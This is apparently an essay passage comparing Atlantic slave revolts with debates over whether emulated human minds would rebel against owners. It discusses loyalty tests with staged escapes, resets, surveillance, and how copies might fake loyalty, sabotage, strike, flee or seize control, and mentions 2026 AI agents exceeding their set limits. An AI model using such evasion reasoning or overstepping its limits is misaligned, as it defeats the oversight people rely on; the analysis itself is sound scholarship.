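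Carrie Gibson's *The Great Resistance* followed in January 2026. According to *Publishers Weekly*, she describes resistance to Atlantic slavery as perhaps the largest and longest insurrection in history, and says that at least 3,500 of some 36,000 slave voyages had a rebellion. That is the high estimate of one in ten, so "at least" overstates it. A *Wall Street Journal* review, quoted by Gibson's publisher, concludes that the resisters "ultimately drove the movement toward emancipation". A long narrative of revolts can make this seem obvious because it gives little attention to governments that ended slavery without a revolt.

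In *How Slaves’ Resistance Secured Liberal Democracy*, an essay on Hazareesingh's book, Richards (2026) comes closest to explaining how revolts and laws were connected. He argues that rebellion made legislators choose between freeing people by law and risking that they would free themselves by force. The crowd at Frederiksted put almost exactly that choice to the Danish governor. The Dutch parliament did not face it in 1862, and British ministers in 1833 had troops who had just put down a rebellion.

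Richards also gives the abolitionists more credit than Hazareesingh does. They invented methods such as the mass boycott and door-to-door petitioning, and some wanted more than a gradual end to slavery. Elizabeth Heyrick, who had justified slave risings as self-defense, thought any compensation should go first to the enslaved, for their years of unpaid work.

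## Arguments over whether emulated workers would rebel, 1994 to 2016

Nobody has yet emulated a human mind, so writers who asked whether emulated workers would rebel had no such revolts to study, unlike historians of slavery. They reasoned instead from economics, from what software makes possible, and from the history of slavery, which they knew to varying degrees. Much of the argument took place in a small-circulation magazine, on a mailing list and on blogs.

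### Hanson's case for integration

In his 1994 essay, Hanson discussed revolt as a possible objection to the economy he described. He expected investors to lend emulations the price of their computers and collect repayment from their wages. The emulations might one day refuse to repay the loans and seize the investors' other property.

He replied that many groups could take over a society by force if their members could coordinate. Young people could refuse to repay their student loans, and short people could kill all the tall people. But short people have tall friends, and anyone who joined such a massacre would have to wonder which group would be next. He said violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, ethnic minorities and slaves. So he wanted emulations to live and work among everyone else, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He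 advised against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them the way people own software or dogs. In a footnote, he applied the same argument to any artificial intelligence capable of wanting to revolt.

The history of slavery supports Hanson's warning about property better than his faith in daily contact. The servants and drivers whom owners in Barbados trusted most helped to start the revolt of 1816, and the rebel Samuel Sharpe was a domestic servant. The free people of color in Saint-Domingue were well integrated into the economy, but some of them took up arms for equal rights. Living close to the people in power gave these rebels information and freedom to move, and without rights it did little to keep the peace. Hanson asked for both contact and rights, but the rights were probably more important.

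### Who would be copied

Hanson's essay also contains a reason to expect less revolt. He imagined someone offering to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If even a few lawyers reason like this, they will keep making copies until the wage falls to about the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person who didn't mind working for very little. Investors would speed this up by lending to people with "extreme and pliable values". Hanson also suspected, though he did not recommend it, that if drugs or torture could make copies more suitable, someone would experiment with them, starting again from the same snapshot each time.

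The bioethicist James Hughes attacked this picture in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007) reproduces the argument the two then had by email in March and April 2006. Hughes objected that competition of this kind would eliminate the emulations who might want unions or minimum wages and leave only those content with subsistence. He wrote that employers already prefer people who work long hours and never organize, and would use drugs or implants to make workers more loyal if they could. He wanted governments to ban these, as they had once banned serfdom, and to pass collective bargaining laws that would reserve at least 30 percent of each emulation's computing time for its own use.

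Hanson answered that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that such laws would be very hard to enforce. Suppose running an emulation costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers would have to pay them $1,000,000 a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would presumably not report him. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer in the world that could run an emulation. Hughes agreed that this would require some form of global government.

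By the same figures, a strike would be hard to win. If 10,000 workers refuse to work for less than $100, copies of John Smith can replace them at a hundredth of the price. São Paulo's planters also replaced workers who walked off the plantations, but the immigrants they hired had to cross the Atlantic first. Copies would be available as soon as there were computers to run them.

Hanson's lawyers might find it easier to organize than Hughes feared, because if most of the people in a trade are copies of one person, they have the same training and nearly the same interests. Hanson thought that some families of copies might centralize the decision about how many more to make to control prices, much as a union does by limiting entry to a trade. In a passage that Econlib quotes, his book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts wages near the cost of the hardware on the assumption that emulations "have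 not organized to avoid competing with each other". A family could keep wages up only until someone outside it with the same skills agreed to let employers copy them for less.

An emulation might also accept low pay without accepting an owner. Hanson expected long-run competition to favor emulations that accumulated the most wealth for their own line of copies, and such emulations would have good reason to resent an owner who took it. Hughes's fear is more convincing if employers choose which minds to copy and own the copies, since they would look for people who didn't want to keep what they earned.

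### Shulman's method for producing loyal copies

Carl Shulman wrote for the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how someone could deliberately produce a loyal workforce. By a superorganism he meant a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His method has five steps:

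1. Save a snapshot of an emulation. Every copy started from it will have the same motives and loyalties to begin with.
2. Start some copies and give them thorough psychological tests. Put them in staged situations, which might include an apparently safe chance to steal or escape.
3. Inspect their software while it runs, to get a clearer picture of where their loyalties lie.
4. If the copies pass, return to the snapshot and start as many workers from it as the job requires.
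5. Delete each worker after a limited time, before experience has changed its values, and start a fresh copy in its place.

The last step is to reset the emulations to a saved state. Shulman thought that an organization could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force with copies of that state, and that there might be enough of them to assign one to every other resident. Planters could never be as sure of the loyalty of their drivers, most of whom were enslaved themselves, or of the maroons who caught runaways under a treaty.

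Shulman also had an economic reason to expect such groups to spread. People work much better when they are fresh, so an employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete it when the task was done. He estimated that this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. Emulations that objected to deletion could not compete, and would eventually be unable to afford the computers they ran on.

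The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar arrangement in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage on slavery and casual death among emulations. He suggested that erasing a tired worker each evening might be cheaper than letting it sleep. He pointed out that this would suit a shop assistant, who may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but not someone writing a book.

Hanson made a broader version of this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. An organization that kept going back to one snapshot would therefore innovate less. He thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wanted without special devotion. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no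 longer pay for its computer.

Their disagreement affects how many emulations an owner could keep permanently loyal by resetting them. If most valuable jobs take months to learn, the workers who do them must run long enough for their values to drift. Shulman partly allowed for this by having employers save a new snapshot once a worker had learned the job. But the employer would then have to test the new snapshot too, because the worker may have learned something else during training.

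### If the copies are unwilling

Shulman's superorganisms consist of emulations who agree to be deleted, and he gives reasons to think that some people would agree. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone with the first view might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. But Shulman also says that "self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape".

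According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson doubted that copies made for a brief task would mind much or resist when the task ended. The reviewer thought that ending them could be a huge source of conflict, since each would have a complete human mind, but pointed out that copies with only enough computing time for their task would have little chance to work out how to save themselves.

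If the emulation doesn't consent, it has an obvious reason to behave well in a test, particularly if it knows that employers stage such situations. If it hides its feelings successfully, the employer will start a million workers from a snapshot of someone who has already decided to escape. The owners in Barbados made a similar mistake when they trusted the people who went on to organize the revolt, though each of those people could mislead only his own owner.

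Inspecting the software would help if the inspectors could understand what they saw. In Hanson's version of emulation, researchers copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. They could examine every simulated cell and still be unable to distinguish loyalty from a good imitation of it. They might learn to do so by experimenting on thousands of copies, probably faster than anyone could by studying living brains. Shulman does not explain how an inspector would identify a motive in the software, so this step is the weakest part of his method while people understand the brain as poorly as Hanson assumed.

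Deleting copies early would also preserve a rebel's determination as reliably as a loyal worker's devotion. A worker who expects its owner to delete it soon has little to lose by rebelling, so the owner would have to conceal the deletion or threaten something worse. Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence.

### What ten thousand tests can rule out

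An invented example shows how much an employer could learn from staged tests alone. The employer starts 10,000 copies of one emulation, places each in a different situation, and finds that none of them rebels. Let p be the chance that a copy would rebel in a situation picked at random. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 10,000 copies behave is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a result would occur only one time in twenty:

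(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the employer now starts a million workers and each meets one such situation, the tests are compatible with anything from no rebels to about 300. If each worker instead meets a new situation every day for a hundred days, the upper bound rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 rebels.

The employer could respond by running more tests. Three million without a rebel would lower the bound to one in a million. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies working at human speed could finish them in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. No planter could have learned nearly as much about anyone he bought. An employer with enough patience could use these tests to make scattered disobedience very rare.

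The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Identical copies in identical situations will do much the same thing, so testing 10,000 of them in one situation is little more useful than testing one. If the employer's staff can think of only 100 situations that really differ, the upper bound is about 3 percent, however many copies they use.

Identical workers would also rebel in a different pattern from a varied group. The table compares two workforces of a million, each with a rebellion rate of 3 in 10,000 when all its workers meet a new situation.

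| | Workers decide separately | All workers respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone rebels | Almost certain | 3 in 10,000 |
| Number of rebels if it happens | About 300 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of rebels | 300 | 300 |

Guards who could easily deal with 300 rebels would be useless against a million. Identical workers would also avoid much of the problem that Marcum and Skarbek think prevented revolts on slave ships, where each captive had a reason to let others go first. A copy that decides to rebel can be fairly confident that the other copies are deciding the same. Slave ship captains bought people from different regions to make it harder for them to organize. An employer could similarly use copies of many different people, but would then have to test each of them.

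But copies would not stay identical for long. Hanson expected an emulation with a million copies to try harder to differ from them, even in its values, and compared this with a claim that twins who grow up together differ more than twins who grow up apart. Such differences would make a revolt by all the copies at once less likely, but would also make the original tests less informative, because the workers would no longer be the people the employer had tested.

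The situations that set off past revolts would be especially hard to stage. Many revolts of the 1790s followed a rumor that a distant government had granted freedom, or the departure of local troops. An employer could feed copies false news of such events to see how they reacted. But emulations that knew about the practice would have reason to doubt such news even when it was true, which might keep them at work when they had a real chance to leave. That effect could be more useful to the employer than the test results.

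### Caplan's docile workers

The most persistent critic of *The Age of Em* was Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in the economics department at George Mason University. On Econlib in June 2016, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. He also asked why employers wouldn't use pain to motivate workers. The book had argued that modern employers almost never hurt their workers, which suggests that pain is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and he thought fear had motivated them powerfully.

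Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan concluded that it was 80 percent wrong. Hanson excluded the passages he thought Caplan had misread or not judged, which lowered the figure to 63 percent, and attributed half of that to a single disagreement. Caplan thought emulations would own nothing, never disagree with one another, and organize only when their masters told them to. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Both men agreed that competition would select the most productive workers, but the most productive people Hanson knew were nothing like robots. He knew of no research suggesting that robot-like people or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan for citations, and Caplan referred him to the literature on the economics of slavery.

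### Four ways to divide control

Hanson read some of that literature and summarized it in *The Future of Slavery*, which he had posted on Overcoming Bias by early July 2016. He treated control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, which an owner and a worker can divide in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who controls what | Hanson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner controls almost everything and uses the threat of pain to get specific actions | Rowing a galley, mining silver, picking cotton |
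| Mixed control | The worker decides many details and keeps some income; the owner rarely inflicts pain | Domestic slaves, and slaves in complex jobs or with good chances to escape |
| Debt | The worker chooses a job and a home, and owes a fixed sum, a share of income, or both | Many slaves in southern American cities |
| Ransom | The owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates | Often a debt that someone else then holds |

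Full control works when the job is simple and the owner can easily see whether the worker is doing it, as Fenoaltea had also argued. Hanson expected emulations to do mostly complex jobs, in which motivation and sabotage matter more. He admitted that emulations would be easier to monitor and to keep from escaping, and that full control might be more efficient in some parts of a large economy. If the law allowed slavery, an owner with a single productive emulation could fill all of those jobs with copies. But he thought that ordinary debt would serve most employers just as well as slavery.

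A reader of the blog supported this conclusion by calculating that if emulations compete until they earn only 0.1 percent more than they cost to run, an owner who spends another 0.1 percent on watching them has no profit left. Another reader at Overcoming Bias thought that owners of computers wouldn't need slaves. They could rent computing time to free emulations and charge nearly everything the tenants earned, since a tenant who couldn't pay would cease to exist. These workers would be legally free but unable to quit, and Caplan thought the freedom to quit mattered more than any other to how employers treat people.

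Hanson's argument is about the cheapest way to get people to work, so it only partly answers whether emulations would be slaves. An owner who finds that rewards work better than pain can give rewards and remain the owner, as planters did when they granted garden plots and free days. The argument also gives little reason to expect peace, because people in the Americas who had some control over their work often organized revolts. Gabriel, who planned the Virginia rising of 1800, was a blacksmith, and Sharpe moved between estates as a deacon. If emulations' jobs require initiative, they could also use that initiative for other purposes, including revolt.

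Hanson said he had found no data on whether buyers valued docility in slaves, but his own summary of American slave prices shows that buyers paid more when the seller guaranteed that a person would not run away. Caplan also had a point when he wrote, in a late July 2016 Econlib post, that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", men who specialized in crushing resistance. Owners clearly wanted docile workers, but the evidence doesn't show that they could have them without giving up anything else. People who led revolts often had the artisan skills that raised a slave's price.

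### Corrections to Hanson's history

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economist Bradley Hansen thought the summary was "a bit too quick" and corrected four of its claims.

Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen pointed out that the share in the South ranged from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that his figure was for the whole United States, although he had written about the South. The figure would be roughly right for the whole country, since nearly four million of about 31 million Americans were enslaved in 1860.

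This correction matters because Hanson used the low figures to argue that no past society had come close to enslaving nearly all its workers. He was thinking of ancient societies and the United States, but in Saint-Domingue and the other sugar islands, the great majority of people were enslaved. Merchants and planters had assembled those populations for their labor, and an employer who started a million copies for the same purpose would be doing something much more like that than like Roman slavery. Saint-Domingue also had the largest slave revolt in the Americas.

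Hansen's second correction concerned sexual abuse. Hanson had called its role in slavery "overrated", arguing that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of the children born to enslaved mothers. Hansen answered that nobody knows the figure. In interviews with former slaves, up to 10 percent told African American interviewers that their father was white. Most enslaved people lived on plantations with fifteen or more enslaved people, so even the low figure could mean that a large share of slaveholders had fathered an enslaved child. Hanson replied that he meant only that the number was smaller than many people think, not that it was trivial.

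He also objected that Hanson treated indentured servitude, in which people sold their labor for a fixed number of years, as a form of slavery. Hanson replied that he had warned readers that people use the word "slavery" in different ways.

The last correction bears on the four arrangements. If debt is usually as good for the owner as slavery, it's puzzling that American planters didn't turn their slaves into debtors. Hanson had suggested that credit markets may have failed, though he thought it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replied that historians have found well-developed credit markets in the South, which planters used to buy more people. Hanson answered that well-developed markets can still fail. If they didn't fail, his other explanation becomes more important, and it implies that competition favored full control as long as the work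 was simple. His forecast for emulations then depends heavily on their work staying complex, but an employer can often divide complex work into simple tasks.

### Caplan's reply

Around 19 July Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps. He argued first that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, and that the law would agree. Second, humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what the copies would wake up to. Third, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know what each worker can do. Fourth, employers of emulations would know, because they could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they did any worse. Fifth, humans would have no reason to give up this control later. Since owners would breed emulations for docility like farm animals, he saw "little reason to fear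 organized rebellion". He did not find this prospect terrible, because he doubted that emulations would be conscious.

The fourth step would remove much of the difficulty that slave owners had in supervising skilled work. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, objected that it works only if the tasks are much alike and stay that way for a long time. He also pointed out that emulations would run much faster than their owners. If a human checked on them once a day, three or four years would pass for them between checks, which he compared to the experience of a ship's crew on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. An owner could appoint faster emulations as supervisors, but would then depend on their loyalty.

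Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he expected the first brain scans to destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either volunteer because they expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. This is a reasonable point about the first emulations, but it applies less to copies that someone starts decades later or that thieves obtain. Hanson had worried about theft since 1994, when he wrote that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves in hidden places.

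Caplan had also estimated the danger if he was wrong that emulations would be docile. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hoped that emulations would leave humans' property alone, much as workers today do with retirees' savings, because emulations and humans would depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan answered that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, he wrote, humans would face around a 40 percent chance each year of losing everything.

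His figures imply about a hundred generations a year, since 0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.6. The result depends heavily on the 0.5 percent, which is only an illustration. At 0.05 percent per generation, the annual chance falls to about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same however long peace has lasted, though a society that had kept the peace for fifty generations might well be more stable than a new one. Still, humans would have little time to notice that relations were getting worse. In Jamaica, rumors of freedom spread for months before the revolt, and at a thousand times human speed those months would take a few hours.

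Caplan thought humans would be safe because emulations would be too docile to rebel, while Hanson thought emulations would have too much to lose. An owner who chose human-like emulations for their initiative and then gave them nothing of their own could not rely on either safeguard.

In the same late July post, Caplan said he expected such harsh treatment because people would feel almost no sympathy for emulations. He believed that sympathy, even for strangers, greatly influences how societies treat people. He expected people to treat emulations worse than animals, and more like video game characters. His evidence was the television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone is a machine. A reader objected that fiction is extremely weak evidence, and mentioned a short story in which a man feels terrible guilt for hurting a robot that shrieks.

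If Caplan is right about sympathy, it would be harder for a revolt by emulations to influence lawmakers as the Jamaican revolt did. British churchgoers had never met Samuel Sharpe's followers, but they regarded them as people, often as fellow Christians, and petitioned Parliament to free them. Voters who saw the emulations only as malfunctioning software would be more likely to respond as Virginia's legislators did to Nat Turner's revolt, by tightening the rules.

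## Whether control of the hardware rules out revolt, strikes and flight

A commenter on Robin Hanson's 2016 Overcoming Bias post about the future of slavery asked whether control of the hardware would make revolt impossible. If so, the history of slave resistance has little relevance to emulations.

An owner who noticed everything and reacted instantly would never face a successful revolt, almost by definition. But a real owner has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, give an order and have somebody carry it out. These steps take time and money, and some of them take people the owner can trust.

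### What the owner can do

| Power | What it allows | The nearest thing planters had |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stopping any or all workers at once, for any length of time | Locking people up |
| Copy | Replacing a worker with another who has the same skills | Buying another person, who needed training |
| Reset | Removing everything a worker has learned since the last snapshot | Nothing |
| Inspect | Recording all that a worker says and does, and the state of the simulated brain | Overseers, drivers and informers |
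| Delete | Killing a worker at no cost, if the owner has a copy | Killing someone, which destroyed valuable property |
| Set speed and surroundings | Deciding how fast workers live, what they see and whom they can talk to | Keeping people on the estate |

The last power follows from the others, since whoever runs an emulation also supplies everything it sees and hears. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, warns that torture, mind control and thought police would work far better in a virtual world than in ours. One reader of the essay thought that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could edit it to make it more cooperative, an idea he called dystopian, but the researchers would first have to know what to change.

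*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), describes an owner who uses all of these powers. In their story, set around 2080, the company OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, and puts her in staged situations. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her simulated brain and tests her again. It often tricks her into believing she has escaped. Even when she behaves well, it regularly erases her memory so she has no time to form plans against it. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values.

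Emma lives through about 10 million years of this, in just under two years of clock time, before OpenMind lets customers use her under close supervision. Her copies then go through about 10 billion more years of tests. Bradley and Saad wrote the story to show how someone could wrong an emulation, not as a forecast. The company's control in the story is still imperfect, because Emma at first turns against its goals when she suffers exclusion, betrayal or bereavement, and further adjustment removes only most of this tendency.

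### Strikes

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies of one emulation at 1,000 times human speed, and all of them refuse to work. The owner deletes them and starts another 1,000 from the last loyal snapshot, which is two years old in the workers' subjective time.

The fresh copies are willing to work but know nothing of the past two years. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so a copy running at 1,000 times human speed can make up the lost training in about 17.5 hours of clock time. If all the strikers did the same job, the owner can retrain one copy and then duplicate it 999 times. If each striker had learned something different, such as the affairs of a different client, the owner has to retrain all 1,000 copies, but can do so at the same time on the computers the strikers had used.

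| | All workers had the same knowledge | Each worker's knowledge differed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies to retrain | 1 | 1,000 |
| Clock time | 17.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Computer time, counting one computer per worker | 17.5 hours | 17,500 hours |
| Computers free for other work meanwhile | 999 | None |

Either way, the owner resumes operations within a day, and losing a day would ruin few businesses. By contrast, Samuel Sharpe timed his strike for the start of the sugar harvest, when idle mills would hurt most, and São Paulo's planters gave way when they were about to lose a whole coffee crop.

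A strike might ruin an owner with a profit margin of only 0.1 percent, the figure that another of Hanson's readers assumed. If retraining kept every computer busy for 17.5 hours, or about 0.2 percent of a year, one such strike a year would turn the owner's profit into an equal loss. If retraining one copy was enough, the owner could rent out the other 999 computers in the meantime and would lose very little. Emulations with varied knowledge would therefore have much more bargaining power than identical ones.

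Slower emulations would have more power too. Those that serve human customers or operate machinery might run at ordinary human speed, so replacing two years of their experience would take two years.

The owner could limit the damage by saving snapshots more often. With one from each of the last 24 months, the owner could find the latest one still willing to work in about five tests, each time testing the middle of the snapshots not yet ruled out. Retraining would then cover at most about a month, which takes 44 minutes. This works only if the emulations can't hide their intentions and those who turn against the owner don't turn back.

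But a reset leaves the cause of the strike in place. If two years in the job turned 1,000 willing people against it, another two probably would too, and the next strike could begin as soon as the retraining ended. The owner would have to train them differently, delete them sooner or improve the job.

Resets would also stop workers from learning from earlier disputes. On Martinique in 1848, people refused to wait for a promised decree partly because they remembered that France had reversed its first abolition. An owner of emulations could promise better terms, break the promise and reset everyone who remembered it.

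### Slow work and the cost of watching

Slow work may be a better tactic than a strike because the owner has to detect it first. Running an emulation that is daydreaming probably takes about as much computation as running one that is solving a problem, so the owner can't learn much from the computer's activity alone.

Comparing copies makes a slowdown easier to detect. If 1,000 copies do similar tasks, a slow one stands out. If they all slow down together, the owner can give the same task to a fresh copy of an old snapshot and compare the times. Matthew Lewis, whose sugar output fell after he stopped the whipping, had no such way to tell refusal from exhaustion.

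The comparison is much less useful for research or negotiation, where nobody knows how long the work should take and a fresh copy would lack the background. Fenoaltea found the same difficulty in slavery, where overseers could see how hard people worked but not how carefully.

Surveillance also costs money. At a profit margin of 0.1 percent, one emulated watcher for every 1,000 workers would use up the entire profit if each watcher cost as much to run as a worker. The reader who assumed this margin said that the best insurance emulations have against slavery is the difficulty of making surveillance profitable.

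He also saw a way around it. An owner could raise one emulation under harsh punishment, copy it, and only pretend to be ready to punish the copies. One upbringing would then make all of them afraid. But the owner still can't tell who is slacking without watching, and the copies may eventually notice that slackers aren't punished.

The argument from thin margins also applies only when many owners compete. The first company with a useful emulation would have few rivals and could probably afford as many watchers as it wanted.

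Tight control can reduce output even when nobody resists. John Hare, a reader at Econlib, once employed a man on work release from prison who did not dare disagree with him, because any complaint would have sent the man back to a cell. Hare found that the man was more productive later, as a free employee. One employer's recollection is weak evidence, but an emulation whose owner could delete it for arguing would have even more reason not to point out the owner's mistakes.

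### Revolt at a thousand times human speed

To revolt, emulations would have to take control of the computers they run on, or of something important in the physical world. Hanson apparently did not think owners could rule this out. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. This is an opponent's summary, and Hanson may have attached conditions to the figure.

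One reason owners might fail to keep control is Peter McCluskey's point against Caplan that workers would experience years between an owner's daily checks. He thought the gap would be more like millennia for top managers, and that a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers had more freedom. The table shows how long a human's absence would seem to workers running at 1,000 times human speed.

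| The owner is away for | The workers experience |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 8 hours of sleep | 11 months |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 2 weeks of vacation | 38 years |

News of the Jamaican revolt of 1831 took about seven weeks to reach London, and by then the fighting was over. At this speed, the workers live through seven weeks in about 70 minutes, so an owner who was away for just over an hour would be as far behind events as the British government was.

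The owner can remove this disadvantage by pausing the emulations. If they run only during a supervisor's eight-hour daily shift, nothing can happen overnight, but the owner loses two-thirds of their output. A simple program could also pause them all when it detected something unusual. But every false alarm would cost money, which gives the owner a reason to make the program less sensitive.

An owner who pauses the emulations still has to find out what happened. In one hour of clock time, 1,000 workers running at 1,000 times human speed produce a million hours of activity, or about 114 years. No human could review that much, so the owner would have to rely on software or other emulations.

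Emulations might also do serious damage without taking control of anything. In the discussion below *3. Uploading*, its author argues that sabotage becomes more effective as technology grows more complex, so even a few skilled people with a deep grievance are dangerous to an advanced society. A reader replied that owners could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. That would probably work, but owners would have to identify the troublemakers first. A reset erases what a worker has learned, but it doesn't repair a faulty design the worker delivered the year before.

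### Emulated guards and managers

Britain kept control of Jamaica even though news of the revolt arrived late, because it already had soldiers on the island. Owners of fast emulations would similarly need guards and managers who ran at the same speed, and other emulations are the obvious candidates for those jobs.

Shulman thought that even governments might struggle to enforce rules on emulations without emulated police. He suggested resetting these police to a loyal snapshot, which would prevent them from coming to sympathize with the people they watched but would also erase what they had learned. A guard reset every morning couldn't notice a plot that developed over months unless earlier guards left notes, which the owner would then have to trust.

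Sympathy might develop quickly. McCluskey expected emulated managers to feel empathy for their workers for the same reason human managers do. He asked what would make an emulated manager care about its own future if it did not believe that emulations have experiences that matter.

Shulman also described a way to use guards who do not trust one another. In his example, two rival states enforce a treaty by each contributing copies of its own loyal emulation to a joint team of inspectors, any of whom can raise the alarm independently. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, and their hosts regularly return them to a saved state so that they can't carry secrets home. An owner could similarly mix guards copied from several people, so that a revolt would need all of them to change sides. The owner would then have to find several trustworthy people to copy instead of one.

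Past owners also relied on guards who had much in common with the people they guarded, with mixed results. Black soldiers helped to put down Bussa's revolt in Barbados, and Jamaica's maroons hunted Sharpe's followers. In Saint-Domingue, the free people of color who made up most of the militia rebelled after whites refused to treat them as equals. In Brazil, officers asked not to chase fugitives, and the country abolished slavery within months.

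The maroons had land and freedom to lose, while the free people of color had property but no political rights. So how an owner treats the guards may matter more than their origins. An owner who wanted reliable emulated guards might have to pay them or guarantee that they won't be deleted. Control of the hardware would then depend partly on the consent of emulations who had won some rights.

Owners might prefer guards that are not copies of people, such as AI systems. In 2026 AI companies reported several cases in which their AI agents exceeded the limits set for them. These cases are weak evidence about emulations, because an emulation would have a human's reasons for wanting to be free, and nobody has shown that these agents wanted to be free. The incidents are better evidence that a company can own the computers without fully controlling what runs on them.

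### Flight

People who fled slavery needed a way to live, neighbors who would not send them back, and owners who had lost the power to pursue them. An emulation would also need another computer and someone willing to run it there.

With current technology, only a large data center could take in a fugitive emulation, and its operators would notice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. The large graphics processor they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes, so one human emulation would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 such processors. Running it at 1,000 times human speed would also take roughly 1,000 times as much processing power.

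In the economy Hanson imagined, computing is cheap enough for employers to run emulations by the million, so a fugitive would have many more possible hosts. But any host would gain the owner's power to pause, reset or delete the fugitive, and the people most eager to run a stolen copy might be those who wanted a worker without rights. The risk of ending up with another employer who uses force could therefore be very high (this risk is γ in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model).

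An escaped emulation would be safe only where the law restrained whoever hosted it as well as its former owner. A country that recognized emulations as people could offer such a refuge, as the French side of St Martin did after 1848 for people enslaved on the Dutch side. Those fugitives could walk across the border, but an emulation would depend on others for the journey and everything afterwards.

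Even successful flight would do less to end slavery than it did in Brazil, because it would not leave owners short of workers. Planters in São Paulo lost a worker each time someone left, and eventually they had nobody to pick the coffee. If a copy of an emulation escapes to another computer, the owner may still have the original at work, or can restart it from a snapshot. Someone with the same memories as the escaped copy, up to that day, would still be enslaved.

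The owner would lose something if the escaped copy sold the same skills for less, but would probably have more to fear from what it told people. It could give evidence about the treatment of every copy that shared its past, while Frederick Douglass could describe only the farms and households he had known.

### Appeals to outsiders

The Jamaican rebels lost, but news of their revolt and of the colonists' revenge helped end slavery within a few years. Emulations that appealed to outsiders would not need to defeat their owner, outlast a reset or find another computer. Their message would have to reach people who could change the law, and those people would have to care.

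Owners could stop the message by cutting emulations off from everyone outside, but they would lose a good deal of useful work, because a lawyer or sales agent who can't talk to clients is of little value. They might lose less by deceiving emulations instead. An emulation with Emma's experience of false escapes would have little reason to believe that a sympathetic stranger was real.

Emulations might have better-placed allies than enslaved people had. *3. Uploading* points out that most people who expected to become slaves would refuse to be copied, and would campaign for the rights of emulations while still alive. If the scan does not kill the person, an emulation also has a living original outside who can vote and hire a lawyer. Hanson expected the first scans to destroy the brain, but even then the emulation might have a family. Emma would have neither an original nor a family, because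 OpenMind made her by combining scans of thousands of volunteers.

The essay also proposes that all the copies of one person share a single vote and set of rights. This would keep anyone from winning elections by copying voters. It would also leave 1,000 enslaved copies with almost no political power, so they would depend on the sympathy of others, as enslaved people in the British colonies did.

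Such allies could use Bradley and Saad's arguments. They list ten ways the company may wrong Emma, including brainwashing her and stunting her development, and argue that much of her treatment would be grossly wrong if done to a human. They do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible, but they conclude that there is a strong presumption against making such minds and shaping them to our purposes, and that development should wait until these problems are resolved.

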